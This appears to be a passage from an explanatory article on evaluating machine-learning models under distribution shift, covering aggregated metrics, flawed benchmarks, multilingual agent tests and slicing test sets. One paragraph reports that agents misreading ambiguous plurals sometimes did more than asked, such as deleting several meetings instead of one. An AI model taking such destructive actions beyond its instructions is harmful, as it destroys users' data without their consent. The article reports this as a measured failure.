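In BREEDS, models with higher accuracy on familiar subpopulations also tended to keep a larger share of that accuracy on new ones. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a pattern can result from averaging over very different kinds of new examples, so the model with the best average on the old data may not be the best choice for every kind.

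Their method, OODSelect, looks for groups of new examples on which the pattern fails. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* explains that they trained thousands of models on data from one setting, tested them on data from another, and looked for examples that the best models in the first setting got wrong. They separated out the most often misclassified examples to avoid mistaking difficult cases for spurious correlations. A good average on data from a new hospital may therefore hide a group of patients on whom the model fails.

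The new data may also not contain the change that matters. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks lack the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. For example, testing a model on skin photographs from a new hospital would not reveal its reliance on surgical ink if doctors there also marked suspicious lesions.

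### Newer models in other languages

Language models still have trouble with some subpopulations that are missing from a typical test set. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks in a simulated phone environment with apps such as email and a calendar. A language model translated the tasks from English into ten other languages. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

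Every agent did worse outside English. The gap ranged from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for a small Qwen model, and using larger Qwen models didn't close it. Kimi 2.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in English but trailed it in the other languages, so a company that tested only in English could have picked the wrong model for users who speak other languages. However, Kimi ran in different software from the other agents because it scored almost zero in theirs, so the comparison between the two is less certain.

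Some failures depended on features of the new languages. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian often don't mark whether a noun is singular or plural, and agents that missed the intended meaning sometimes did more than the user had asked. For example, an agent could delete several meetings instead of one. Slicing the English tasks would not have revealed these failures.

Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the overall gap to the agents, 35% to translation defects and 10% to errors in the automatic grading. If these proportions held for each agent, about 5 to 10 points of each agent's gap would be due to the agent itself.

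Faults in a test can also produce nearly all of a gap in scores. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school math problems translated by humans into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. But the grading program was written for English number formats, so it read the French "2.000" as 2 instead of 2,000. Fixing this raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. The English score also rose, leaving a gap of 1.2 points instead of 17.6.

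This doesn't contradict the results for agents. After the corrections, GPT-5 scored at least 98% in every language, so the problems were too easy to show much difference. Peter and colleagues also looked for bad translations mainly in questions that most strong models got wrong, and correcting those is more likely to raise scores than lower them. Still, the French result is a good reason to check a new test set before blaming the model.

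### The case for slicing anyway

Slicing needs no new data, takes almost no extra effort once the predictions exist, and shows which kind of input the model fails on. If the model scored low on German reviews with negation, the company would know where to start looking for the problem, which it would not learn from a low average on all German reviews.

Finer slices may also reveal a shift that one set of slices misses. Suppose 20 of the old reviews with negation were sarcastic and A got 12 of them right. With a separate slice for sarcasm, the company could have predicted the new accuracy of 77.5%. This estimate would have been rough, since the score on 20 reviews has a margin of error of about 21 points, but it would have been a warning. Slicing can therefore help predict the effects of more shifts if the test set is varied, even if it has few examples of some kinds of input.

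### Tests to add

| Possible change | Useful test |
|---|---|
| A new subpopulation | Label examples from it and score the model on them |
| Different inputs within a slice | Label a random sample of recent inputs from the slice |
| A different relation between input and label | Relabel old examples by the current rules, and compare cases with and without the suspected clue |
| Inputs chosen to cause failure | Have people or a program search for inputs that fool the model |

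If examples of a new subpopulation don't exist yet, the company can borrow the idea behind BREEDS. It could train a model without any reviews of kitchen products and then test it on those reviews. This would show how well the training method works for an unfamiliar type of product, though not how well the final model would do on any particular new type. The company could also hold out the most recent reviews as a test set to measure how quickly performance declines over time.

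Even a small sample can be enough to detect a change within a slice. If the company labeled 100 recent reviews that contain negation, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in A's accuracy from 75% to 60%. It should draw these reviews at random, because reviews that customers or staff had reported as misclassified would make A look worse than it is.
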